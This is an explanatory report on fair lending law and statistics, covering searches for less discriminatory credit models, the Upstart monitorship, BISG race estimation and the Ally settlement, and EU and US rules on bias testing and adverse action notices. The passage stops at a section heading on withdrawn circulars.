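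In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues trained about 4 million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages, repeating each training procedure thousands of times to measure how much the resulting models differed. Among models of the same type trained for the same task, the gap between two groups' selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. Renting servers for all this computing would have cost about $165. But each model learned from at most 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect less variation at a lender with hundreds of thousands of loans.

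*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black et al., 2024) argues that, because of multiplicity, lenders should have to make a reasonable search for alternatives. In a lawsuit, that task traditionally falls to the plaintiff, who usually has neither the model nor the data. The lender has both and can compare candidate models before turning anyone down. Skeptics reply that a search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues quote a financial services blog's complaint that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed".

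### How much accuracy to give up

The search can be written as a constrained optimization:

minimize D(f) over the candidate models f, subject to L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε

Here D is the disparity between groups, L is the loss (a measure of prediction error), f\* is the most accurate candidate model, and the tolerance ε is how much extra loss the lender will accept. Suppose a lender has four candidates, measures loss as 1 − AUC, and wants to raise the adverse impact ratio (AIR) for Black applicants.

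| Model | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | AIR for Black applicants | AIR for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.740 | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.739 | 60% | 47% | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.736 | 60% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.726 | 60% | 54% | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The lender must keep model A if ε is zero, but would choose B if ε is 0.002, C if it is 0.005, and D if it is 0.015. The choice of ε matters as much as the quality of the search. Black and colleagues interviewed people working on fair lending and heard of lenders that build thousands of candidates and pick the fairest within 1 to 2 percent of the best performance. In this example, the lender would choose C with a tolerance of 1 percent of the AUC and D with a tolerance of 2 percent.

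Regulators have never set a numerical value for ε. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a companion paper to Black et al.'s article, compares the wording they have used. The Department of Housing and Urban Development rejected a requirement that alternatives be "equally effective", while examination procedures for credit have used both that phrase and "approximately equally effective". In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB named three possible alternatives to each company's policy on dealer markups, even though all of them would have reduced interest revenue. This suggests that regulators sometimes expected a lender to give up some income, but it doesn't show how much.

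### Four ways to search

The simplest method is to drop one feature, retrain the model, and see whether the disparity shrinks without much loss of accuracy. Lenders can also replace a feature with a better version. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives the example of gross income, which can disadvantage elderly applicants because it ignores differences in tax. A lender could instead give extra weight to nontaxable income.

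Changes like these are easy to explain to a court, but dropping features one at a time finds few of the possible alternatives. Some disparities shrink only when several features are removed together, and 50 features have more than a quadrillion possible subsets, too many to try them all.

A lender can also train many models and choose among them. It varies the training sample, the features, or settings such as the depth of the trees, discards models whose accuracy falls outside the tolerance, and keeps the remaining one with the smallest disparity. The lender uses the protected attribute only to compare the finished models.

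Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested this method on census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000. From batches of up to 100 retrained models, they picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, then measured its gap on another set. They also measured utility, the share of good candidates a model accepts minus a weighted share of the bad ones. Compared with the average model in the batch, the chosen decision trees had a gap about 4.5 points smaller, with no statistically significant change in utility. For logistic regression, the gap fell by 1.7 points and utility fell by 0.019. For random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, resampling cut the gap by 1 point and raised utility slightly. On a much smaller German credit data set, where the gap was already tiny, no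 method reduced it significantly.

Hays and colleagues propose that a lender decide how much a reduction in disparity is worth, then stop searching once the expected benefit of one more model falls below the cost of training it. If all the candidates come from the same random procedure, the chance that the 60th beats all of the previous 59 is 1 in 60. Their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the expected gain, which the lender could show to a court. In their tests, the gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in some cases were extremely small after fewer than 10. The limit applies only to repeating the same procedure, so a search with different features might still find a better model.

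A fairness penalty builds the search into training. The algorithm minimizes

prediction loss + λ × disparity

If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As the lender raises λ, it gets models with smaller disparities and usually larger losses, and it can pick the last one within ε. Adversarial debiasing is a version of this method in which a second model supplies the penalty. A penalty steers each training run toward a smaller disparity, so the lender doesn't have to rely on finding a good candidate by chance. But because approvals are yes-or-no decisions, training usually minimizes a smooth approximation of the disparity, and the best model by that approximation may not be the best by the actual disparity.

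Gillis and colleagues avoid approximations by searching all linear models of the lender's data, which are essentially scorecards that add up weighted features. They require the alternative to do no worse than the lender's current model on two error rates:

- the share of applicants who would repay but whom the model rejects
- the share of applicants who would default but whom the model approves

Matching overall accuracy would not protect the lender in the same way. Suppose an alternative model approves 10 more people who repay and 10 more who default. It makes the same number of errors as the current model, but with the earlier figures of $900 earned on a repaid loan and $5,100 lost on a default, the lender earns $42,000 less.

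Within these limits, the method finds the linear model with the smallest disparity. If the search finishes without finding an improvement, that proves no linear model within the limits has a smaller disparity on that data. The lender could use this proof as a defense, although it does not rule out a better boosted-tree model or one that uses other data. Gillis and colleagues tested the method on real consumer finance data and found less discriminatory alternatives across several prediction tasks.

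Such a proof would be much harder to obtain for all possible models. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. But a lender with complete information about its applicants could quickly find a model that comes very close.

They also show that different default rates do not by themselves force a lender to choose between accuracy and equal approval rates. If two groups of 500 applicants have repayment rates of 90 and 80 percent, a lender with perfect foresight would approve 450 people from the first and 400 from the second. It could equalize approval rates by rejecting 50 applicants from the first group who would repay, which would lower its utility from 1 to about 0.94. For any model with a utility below 0.94, there is therefore in principle an alternative with equal approval rates that performs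 at least as well. Real credit models are far less accurate than that. But a lender might need to know who will repay to find this alternative, so the result does not show that a usable one exists.

### Comparing types of model on mortgage applications

Tuning one type of model can take expertise and computing power that small lenders lack. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) propose starting with a "horizontal" search across different types of model. Their framework is relational, meaning that it compares each model with the other available ones, not with a fixed standard of fairness. Most of these researchers work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, one of the groups suing over the repeal of the effects test.

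They trained five types of model on US mortgage applications from 2021, using each applicant's income, the loan's size and purpose, and facts about the neighborhood. They then compared the models' errors for white and Black applicants. The table gives three of the gaps between the two groups in percentage points. A true positive is a correct positive prediction, and a false positive is an incorrect one.

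| Model | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in how often positive predictions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Nearest neighbors | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Single decision tree | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 24 | 43 | 3 |

The random forest has the largest gaps by the first two measures and the smallest by the third. A lender searching for the model with the smallest disparity would therefore find a different one depending on which measure it used.

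To compare practical effects, the researchers simulated a single lender with $1 billion to lend, which approves the applicants it considers safest until the money runs out. They plotted the expected value of its loans against the share of Black applicants it would deny. The random forest without race as an input produced the highest loan value but a high denial rate for Black applicants. Naive Bayes with race as an input had the lowest denial rate. Adding race generally raised loan values and often lowered Black applicants' denial rates, although US law forbids lenders to use race this way.

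The data do not record defaults, so the models predicted whether lenders had denied an application. The simulation assumed that every denied loan would have defaulted and every approved one would have been repaid. A model could therefore score well by copying lenders' past mistakes, including discriminatory ones. The comparison illustrates an easy first step in a search, but it does not establish which type of model has a smaller disparity while predicting repayment equally well.

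### The monitoring of Upstart

The most detailed public record of a search at a working lender comes from Upstart, the online lender that employs Sharma. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders using education data charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint a law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor with access to its model and data.

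Upstart's model predicts both default and early repayment because both affect what investors earn. Before testing began, the company switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80 percent of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as the rest.

The fourth and last report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), summarizes the results. The monitor found no evidence that any single feature was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not test for combinations formed inside the model. The AIR for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for starting a search, but no price differences were large enough to meet its pricing threshold.

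The monitor then tried many combinations of features and settings. Most of the resulting models were too inaccurate or did not improve approval ratios. An earlier report in the series, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), compares two of the better models with Upstart's. The errors are in points on Upstart's confidential accuracy measure, and the financial estimates assume that Upstart's predictions are exactly right.

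| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of the banks and investors funding the loans | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| AIR for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |

Model 2 predicted default as well as Upstart's model did, so its extra error came from its predictions of early repayment. Upstart would have earned more from either alternative because it collects a fee on each loan, but its funding partners might have earned less and taken their money elsewhere.

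The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how much extra error was acceptable. The monitor estimated that the average error of Upstart's model would typically vary by about 10 points from one validation sample to another. The monitor argued that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative with an average error within 10 points of the model's should also meet its business needs. This standard would allow Model 2 but not Model 4. Upstart instead compared two models on the same samples and tested whether one was consistently more accurate.

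The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose Upstart's model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five samples. Its average error is 500, with a standard error of about 7. An alternative whose error is 5 points higher on every sample averages 505, which is within the monitor's range. But Upstart would reject it because it did worse on every sample.

Upstart's comparison better tests which model is more accurate, because it uses the same easy and hard samples for both. The monitor asked whether the difference was large enough to matter, which is closer to the legal question. But the monitor's range is an awkward measure of that, because it depends on how much data the lender uses for validation. With 15 samples instead of 5, the monitor calculated a range of only about 5 points. A lender with less data would have to tolerate a larger loss of accuracy, even if the loss cost it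 just as much money.

A more serious practical problem with requiring equal accuracy is that lenders choose their original models for accuracy, so an alternative chosen partly for fairness will usually be slightly less accurate. The monitor warned that under such a rule lenders would rarely adopt an alternative, and testing could become "window-dressing". The monitor also noted that some lenders accept an alternative if a standard accuracy measure falls by no more than 5 percent. Upstart replied that its business depends on investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. But Upstart also said it typically skips model updates that improve accuracy by less than 1 point, so it would struggle to argue that losing less than 1 point matters.

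Upstart did not deploy Model 2, because it had updated its own model before the monitor finished. The company adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever the AIR for a group falls below 0.90. It planned to use its newer method, adversarial debiasing, mainly when the ratio is below 0.80, citing the cost. The monitor did not verify how well that method works. The monitor acknowledged that a court might agree with Upstart about accuracy.

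### Results on new data and effects on other groups

A search can find improvements that exist only in the lender's test data. Suppose 100 candidate models all have a true approval gap of 10 points, but each measurement is off by about 1 point. The best candidate will appear to have a gap of about 7.5 points, but its gap among new applicants will be about 10.

The usual remedy is to measure the chosen model on data not used in the search, as Laufer and colleagues did. Their improvements on census data held up on the new records. The chosen model had the smallest gap in its batch 30 to 73 percent of the time on the census data and less than 2 percent of the time on the German data. They argue that a lender should not be punished merely for rejecting a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory.

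A plaintiff could also exploit the difference between old and new data. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves everyone in the old file who repaid and everyone in the file of new applicants. The rule has perfect accuracy on the old file and no disparity on the new one, but it would be useless for lending. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how a court can reasonably expect it to perform in future. They would judge whether a lender was at fault using only the data it had before adopting its model. Newer data could still help a court decide which model the lender should use from then on.

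Differences in accuracy can shrink on new data too. At Upstart, the monitor trained two models on loans from before December 2018. The less discriminatory one was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of the five parts of the newer data. This supports the monitor's view that small losses of accuracy may not matter in practice. The evidence is limited, though, because the monitor used a simplified version of Upstart's model and had used data that included the later loans to choose which features to remove.

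Reducing one group's disparity can also increase another's. In the example with four candidates, moving from A to C raises the AIR for Black applicants from 0.75 to 0.83 but lowers the AIR for women from 0.96 to 0.88. Upstart's monitor would have rejected C, because it refused any alternative that pushed another group's ratio below 0.90. Under that rule, a lender with an ε of 0.005 would choose B, which keeps the AIR for women at 0.90 or higher but raises the AIR for Black applicants less than C does.

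Gillis and colleagues suggest minimizing the largest disparity between any two groups. This stops a lender from fixing one gap by creating a bigger one, but a small gap can still grow until it matches the largest. Checking more groups also means smaller samples. Upstart's monitor did not assess disparities for American Indian or multiracial applicants because it could not reliably identify those applicants.

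These conflicts do not always arise. Model 2 raised approval ratios for both Black and Hispanic applicants, and every other group stayed above parity. But the monitor did not check whether Model 2 estimated risk less accurately for some groups, and a model can raise a group's approval rate by underestimating its risk. At the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, the blind model already underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, and a search for higher approval rates alone could have favored models that made this error worse.

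### Using protected attributes to train or choose a model

To search for a model with smaller disparities, a lender needs to know or estimate applicants' race or sex. The scoring model is not allowed to use this information, but it is less clear whether the lender may use it during training or to choose among finished models.

Those who defend such uses rely partly on the earlier argument that the final model scores everyone by the same formula. They add that the lender has to choose among its candidate models somehow, and that ignoring a fairer one could make the lender liable under the effects test. This defense is easiest to make when training does not use race. Laufer and colleagues note that their retraining method never explicitly models disparity and produces a selection rule that does not use the protected attribute.

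Opponents object, as they do to the effects test, that the lender is still making a decision because of race. The CFPB's revised comment on proxies strengthens this objection because it covers criteria designed to favor a group as well as those designed to harm one. Read literally, the comment could cover a model chosen to help a group.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, gives each side some support. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A lender that compares models before using any of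 them is more like an employer designing a test, though its position becomes closer to New Haven's if it switches models after seeing who was approved.

A fairness penalty is harder to defend than choosing among finished models, because it can train the model to use proxies in a group's favor. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, group members were more likely than others to have short credit histories. A strong enough penalty would make the model underestimate the risk of everyone with a short history, because that raises the group's approval rate. Credit history would then serve as a proxy for group membership, even though group membership isn't an input to the finished model.

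Choosing among models trained without the attribute makes this less likely, since no training run searches for such features. But a lender that compares thousands of candidates will tend to pick one that happens to rely on them. Courts have given little guidance on where to draw the line. Gillis and colleagues note that lending cases rarely reach the question of alternatives, and in 2022 Relman Colfax knew of no decision on how good an alternative must be in circumstances like Upstart's.

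## Testing for discrimination when race and sex are not recorded

A lender needs to know which group each applicant belongs to in order to measure an approval gap or search for a model with a smaller one. Mortgage lenders ask applicants for this information, but lenders that offer credit cards, car loans and personal loans generally may not. The ban makes it harder for them to discriminate, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect. These lenders and their regulators usually estimate race from names and addresses instead.

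### What a lender may ask

Under the CFPB's text of Regulation B, any lender may ask applicants about race, color, religion, national origin or sex to test its own compliance with ECOA. The lender must tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that federal law forbids it to hold an answer or a refusal against them. If staff will fill in missing answers from an applicant's appearance or surname, the lender must disclose that too. Accounts of the ban on asking often make it sound absolute. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) write that card and car lenders may not ask applicants their race, and mention only in a footnote that lenders may invite applicants to state it voluntarily.

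ECOA does not expressly forbid these questions. The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B before the CFPB existed, added the ban on the theory that lenders who don't know an applicant's race are less likely to use it. According to its *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003), the Federal Reserve Board proposed to lift the ban for nonmortgage credit in 1995 and again in 1999. The Justice Department and most federal financial regulators supported the 1999 proposal because they wanted data for enforcement. Most lenders who commented opposed it because they feared lawsuits based on unreliable data, offending applicants, and being required to collect the data later. The Board kept the ban and created the exception for self-tests.

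Banks and finance companies rarely use the exception to collect race or sex, according to *Compliance in the Indirect Automotive Market* (2020), a guide by the consulting firm Charles River Associates.

### Mortgage records

Mortgage lenders have had to record race and sex since 1977. In 1989, Congress amended the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) to add a similar duty covering more types of loan. The public HMDA file lists each application with its census tract, the race the applicant reported and the lender's decision. Researchers and advocates can therefore compare a mortgage lender's denial rates by race without its cooperation, which they cannot do for a card issuer. But the file does not record defaults, so they can't use it to tell whether a lender misjudged anyone's risk.

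HMDA records can also be used to check estimates of race. A researcher can estimate applicants' race from other data and see how much the measured gap differs from the one found using the race they reported. Much of the evidence about these estimates comes from such checks, although mortgage applicants may differ from people who finance a car.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers first developed for health care data. The literature calls its result a "race proxy", a different use of the word from a permitted feature that stands in for race in a lending model. Bayes' rule gives

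P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race, surname)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". BISG assumes that among people of the same race, surname has no bearing on where they live. The formula then needs only figures that the census publishes:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Dividing each group's product by the sum of the products for all groups turns them into probabilities.

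The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains how the agency applied the method. The agency took P(race | surname) from a census list of 151,671 surnames. In that list, 73 percent of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white. P(place | race) is the share of a group's U.S. adult population that lives in the applicant's neighborhood.

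Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 3 of every 100,000 Black adults in the country and 1 of every 100,000 white adults, so it is three times as likely an address for a Black adult. The probability that the applicant is Black is

(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75

The neighborhood can have more white residents than Black ones. If the country has five white adults for every Black adult, this neighborhood has three Black residents for every five white ones.

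The assumption about surnames fails when relatives live near each other. The method also doesn't cover the roughly 10 percent of Americans whose surnames are not on the list, and the CFPB left such people out of its analyses. To estimate sex, the CFPB used first names and Social Security records.

In *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, Zhang (2018) checked several methods of predicting race against the race that mortgage applicants had reported and found that BISG predicted it best. Coots and colleagues used estimates of this kind to audit an online loan platform. But a method can predict race well for most individuals and still misestimate the gap between groups.

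### Assigning labels or using weights

An analyst can turn the probabilities into labels by counting everyone above a threshold, such as 0.8, as a member of the group and dropping people who pass the threshold for no group. Alternatively, the analyst can use the probabilities as weights. An applicant with a 0.75 probability of being Black then counts as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a white one. A group's weighted approval rate is

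sum of (probability × decision) / sum of probabilities

where the decision is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial.

Chen and colleagues worked out mathematically how each approach goes wrong. In their example, a high-income neighborhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a low-income neighborhood has 30 from A and 70 from B. The analyst knows only where each applicant lives. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone in the high-income neighborhood is labeled A and everyone in the low-income neighborhood is labeled B. The table shows the results of both approaches for two of their lending policies and for a third that reverses the second.

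| Approval rates | True gap (A minus B) | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income: everyone. Low-income: nobody | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| High-income: A 70%, B 80%. Low-income: A 20%, B 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| High-income: A 80%, B 70%. Low-income: A 30%, B 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Labels overstate the gap in every row because they replace a comparison of groups with a comparison of neighborhoods. Weights give the exact answer when the lender treats neighbors alike. Under the third policy, which favors A over B within each neighborhood, weights understate the gap by more than a quarter. This is a serious weakness, since different treatment of similar neighbors is the kind of discrimination an auditor most wants to find.

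In general, the error in a group's weighted approval rate is

− (average covariance of membership and approval among applicants with the same data) / (group's share of applicants)

The covariance is zero if applicants with the same data have the same chance of approval whatever their race. Chen and colleagues point out that this holds for an algorithm's decisions if the analyst estimates race from all of the algorithm's inputs. An auditor of a fully automated lender could therefore, in principle, get an unbiased estimate of the gap by using every feature in the model, along with name and address, to estimate race. The auditor would first need a sample of applicants whose race is known.

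Without such an assumption, the data may be consistent with very different gaps. Under the second policy, the analyst sees 73 approvals in one neighborhood and 27 in the other. Members of B could have received anywhere from 3 to 57 of these 100 approvals, so A's approval rate could be anywhere from 94 percentage points higher than B's to 14 points lower. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reports that Kallus and two coauthors proved in 2022 that this problem is general and showed how to calculate the range of possible gaps.

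Chen and colleagues also tested both approaches on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public file has no names, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. Labels overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weights understated them.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased both the overstatement and the share of applicants without a label, which grew from 6.5 to 63 percent. The Black applicants who kept their label lived in heavily Black tracts, where lenders approved them less often than Black applicants elsewhere. The overstatement was smaller at the lower threshold only because two errors partly canceled out, which an auditor cannot count on.

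### Errors in regression audits

Audits commonly use a regression to compare applicants who have similar finances but differ in race. Xin and colleagues studied what happens when the analyst puts the most likely label into the regression in place of reported race. Each label covers people of several races, so the measured effect for a label is a mixture:

effect for label j = sum over races k of (share of people labeled j who belong to k) × (true effect for k)

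Mixing usually pulls the groups' averages together and makes the gap look smaller.

They tested this on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, whose public registration records include name, address and reported race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They labeled each voter's race using a version of BISG that also uses first names. Of the people labeled Black, 74 percent had reported being Black and 22 percent white. Only 65 percent of the voters who had reported being Black were labeled Black.

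| Premium compared with white voters | Reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +$2.66 | +$1.71 | +$3.42 |
| Hispanic | +$3.55 | +$2.52 | +$3.32 |
| Asian | +$2.04 | +$1.68 | +$1.77 |

The table's second column follows from the formula. Given the true effects, the formula predicts that people labeled Black pay only $2.08 more than white voters, because many people with that label are white. It predicts that people labeled white pay $0.37 more than white voters, because that label covers 140,072 Black voters, among others. The predicted gap between the two labeled groups is therefore $1.71.

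The actual regression on estimated race gave $3.42 for Black voters, which is 29 percent too high. The errors in the labels varied with the racial makeup of the ZIP code and remained correlated with premiums, and for Black voters this outweighed the mixing. With controls for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimate was still too high, at $2.27 compared with $1.74 using reported race.

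In these data, premiums differ only by ZIP code, age and sex. Location therefore matters more than it would in a credit model that uses each applicant's payment record, so the upward error may be smaller in lending. Mixing would still occur in any audit that uses labels, and an auditor who doesn't know which error is larger cannot tell whether the measured gap is too big or too small.

### The Ally settlement

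In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty, in what the CFPB called the government's largest auto loan discrimination settlement. Ally set an interest rate based on each borrower's risk, let car dealers add a markup, and shared the extra revenue with the dealers. The agencies concluded that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher markups than similar white borrowers. Dealers chose the markups, rather than a scoring model, but the agencies faced the same measurement problem because Ally's loan data did not include race.

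Craig (2016) objected in *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* that the CFPB could not know which borrowers Ally had harmed and would send payment letters to many people outside the affected groups. This objection is stronger against the payments than against the finding of a gap. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 0.75 probability of belonging to a group, about 750 of them do. An analyst looking for a gap can use that total without knowing which borrowers belong to the group, but whoever mails the checks needs to know which ones do.

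Other critics disputed the gap itself. Baines and Courchane (2014), in *Fair Lending*, studied car loans for a lenders' trade association. According to NADA, the car dealers' association, the study found that the CFPB's method overestimated the number of African Americans by 41 percent. NADA also complained that the method ignored business reasons for a lower markup, such as matching a competitor's offer. Both associations had an interest in the result. In the CFPB's own test on mortgage applicants, adding up the probabilities overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by only 4 percent, according to Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026).

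Auto Remarketing's *New AFSA Study Refutes CFPB Allegations* reports that an 80 percent threshold in the industry study correctly identified African Americans less than 25 percent of the time. This probably means that fewer than a quarter of African Americans had an estimated probability of being African American above 80 percent, not that most people above the threshold belonged to other groups.

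The criticism also comes from outside the industry. Xin and colleagues report that Zhang, who worked for a federal bank regulator, also found that regressions using BISG tended to overstate gaps in mortgage data. The size of the Ally estimate is therefore open to doubt, but it is more likely that some gap existed in the market. Research the Chicago Fed published in 2023 again found disparities in dealer-arranged car loans and identified racial animus among dealers as the likely source of Black borrowers' higher rates. This research also relied mainly on surnames and addresses, so it shares part of the measurement problem.

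In a 2015 report, Republican staff of a House committee called the CFPB's work "junk science". In May 2018, Congress and the president nullified the agency's bulletin on car lending but left ECOA and Regulation B unchanged.

### Collecting the data behind a wall

A lender could avoid errors in estimated race by asking applicants their race under the self-test exception. The Federal Reserve Board's 2003 rule requires the lender to keep the answers separate from application and loan files. Only the people running the test may use them, and never in a credit decision.

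The lender does not need an answer from every applicant, since it may test a single product or branch. With 2,000 answers from each of two groups and approval rates near 50 percent, sampling error in the gap between those rates would usually be no more than about 3 percentage points. But applicants who decline to answer could differ from those who respond, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

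The law gives lenders some protection when they test themselves for discrimination. According to the CFPB's section on self-tests, neither agencies nor applicants can obtain the results to prove a violation of ECOA. To keep this protection, the lender must correct any violation that the test shows more likely than not occurred. The lender loses the protection if it voluntarily discloses any part of the results, even in its own defense, so it cannot publicize a good result and keep the details private.

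The protection also does not apply to lawsuits filed solely under state law. This gap has mattered more since the July 2026 repeal, because state law is now the basis for many of the disparate impact claims against credit card and car lenders. A lender that records race may be creating evidence for such a lawsuit.

A statistical analysis of existing loan files does not count as a self-test, which presumably excludes most work with BISG. Lenders may still claim attorney-client privilege for such an analysis. A self-test must also serve specifically to check compliance. The exception therefore probably does not cover a lender that collects race mainly to train or select models, even less discriminatory ones, unless the lender is correcting a likely violation.

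### Leaving the data with a third party

Xin and colleagues point to data intermediaries as another option, and a UK government body also recommended them in 2023. The lender would send its decisions to an organization that holds data on race. That organization would match the records and return only approval rates for each group. Nobody at the lender would learn an applicant's race, so nobody there could use it in a decision.

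The intermediary would still need accurate data. Some public records, such as North Carolina's voter file, include reported race, but that file leaves out people who are not registered to vote. The intermediary would also have to withhold results for very small groups, since an approval rate based on one or two people can reveal whether they were approved.

### The EU's permission to test for bias

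The European Union restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and other "special categories", but its AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. The act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and it originally limited the exception to companies that develop high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which also covers companies that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI. A bank that buys a scoring model can therefore rely on the exception to test the model. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

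The permission is narrow. It applies only in exceptional cases, when processing the data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. A lender that relies on Article 4a must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work
- limit reuse of the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonyms
- control and document who has access
- keep the data from other parties
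- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- record why it needed the data

Estimates of race contain known errors, which could help a lender justify using reported ethnicity. Sex and age are not special categories of data, so a lender can test for gaps between men and women under ordinary data protection rules.

Article 4a lets a lender process the data but does not require applicants to supply it. It also does not require a bank to check for bias in a scoring model that it uses but did not develop. Developers of high-risk credit models will have that duty, but the Omnibus postponed it from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

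This permission is difficult to combine with an outside audit because other parties may not access the data. In the United States, a lender can show its self-test results to an outside auditor without losing their legal protection, and it must generally keep the records for 25 months. An EU lender relying on Article 4a apparently could not give an auditor the ethnicity data itself, and after deleting that data, the lender would have to collect it again to test its next model.

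## Requiring lenders to state the reasons for a denial

To explain a denial, a lender needs only its model and the application, whereas a test for disparities requires data on race or sex. US lenders have had to give applicants reasons for denials since the 1976 amendments to ECOA, when most decisions came from a loan officer or a short scorecard. A lender that uses machine learning first has to work out which factors led its model to deny the application, and different methods that the rules allow can give different answers.

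### What a notice must contain

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. It must send an adverse action notice if it denies credit or makes some unfavorable changes to an existing account. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which lets the lender either state specific reasons in the notice or tell applicants that they may ask for the reasons within 60 days. Applicants who accept a counteroffer, such as a higher interest rate, generally get no reasons under ECOA, so the rule gives applicants much less information about pricing than about denials.

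The reasons must be specific, so a lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the section, adds that reasons from a scoring system must relate only to factors the system scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

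The lender must give the actual reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repayment. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

When a lender combines a model with human review, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If an application passes the model and a loan officer then rejects it, the lender must give the officer's reasons.

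The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so disclosing them does not satisfy ECOA. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that an applicant's rights can also depend on where the lender got a record. For example, if a rental history came from a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied it.

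### Informing applicants and deterring discrimination

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces two aims of the notices to the act's legislative history. One is to show applicants where they fell short so they can improve their finances or correct an error in their records. The other is to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they must explain their decisions.

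Having to state reasons could plausibly deter a loan officer from rejecting applicants on forbidden grounds. An officer who rejected a woman for being married had to admit it or invent another reason, which might not match her file. The rule can't deter a training algorithm this way, but it can affect which model a lender chooses. If a lender can't extract accurate reasons from a model, it can't lawfully use that model to deny credit, however well the model predicts default.

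Naming whatever drove the decision helps deter discrimination, but an applicant may be better helped by a reason they can act on. A 22-year-old can pay down a credit card but cannot quickly build a ten-year credit history. The commentary puts accuracy first, requiring a lender to disclose a short history if that was a principal reason for the denial.

### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

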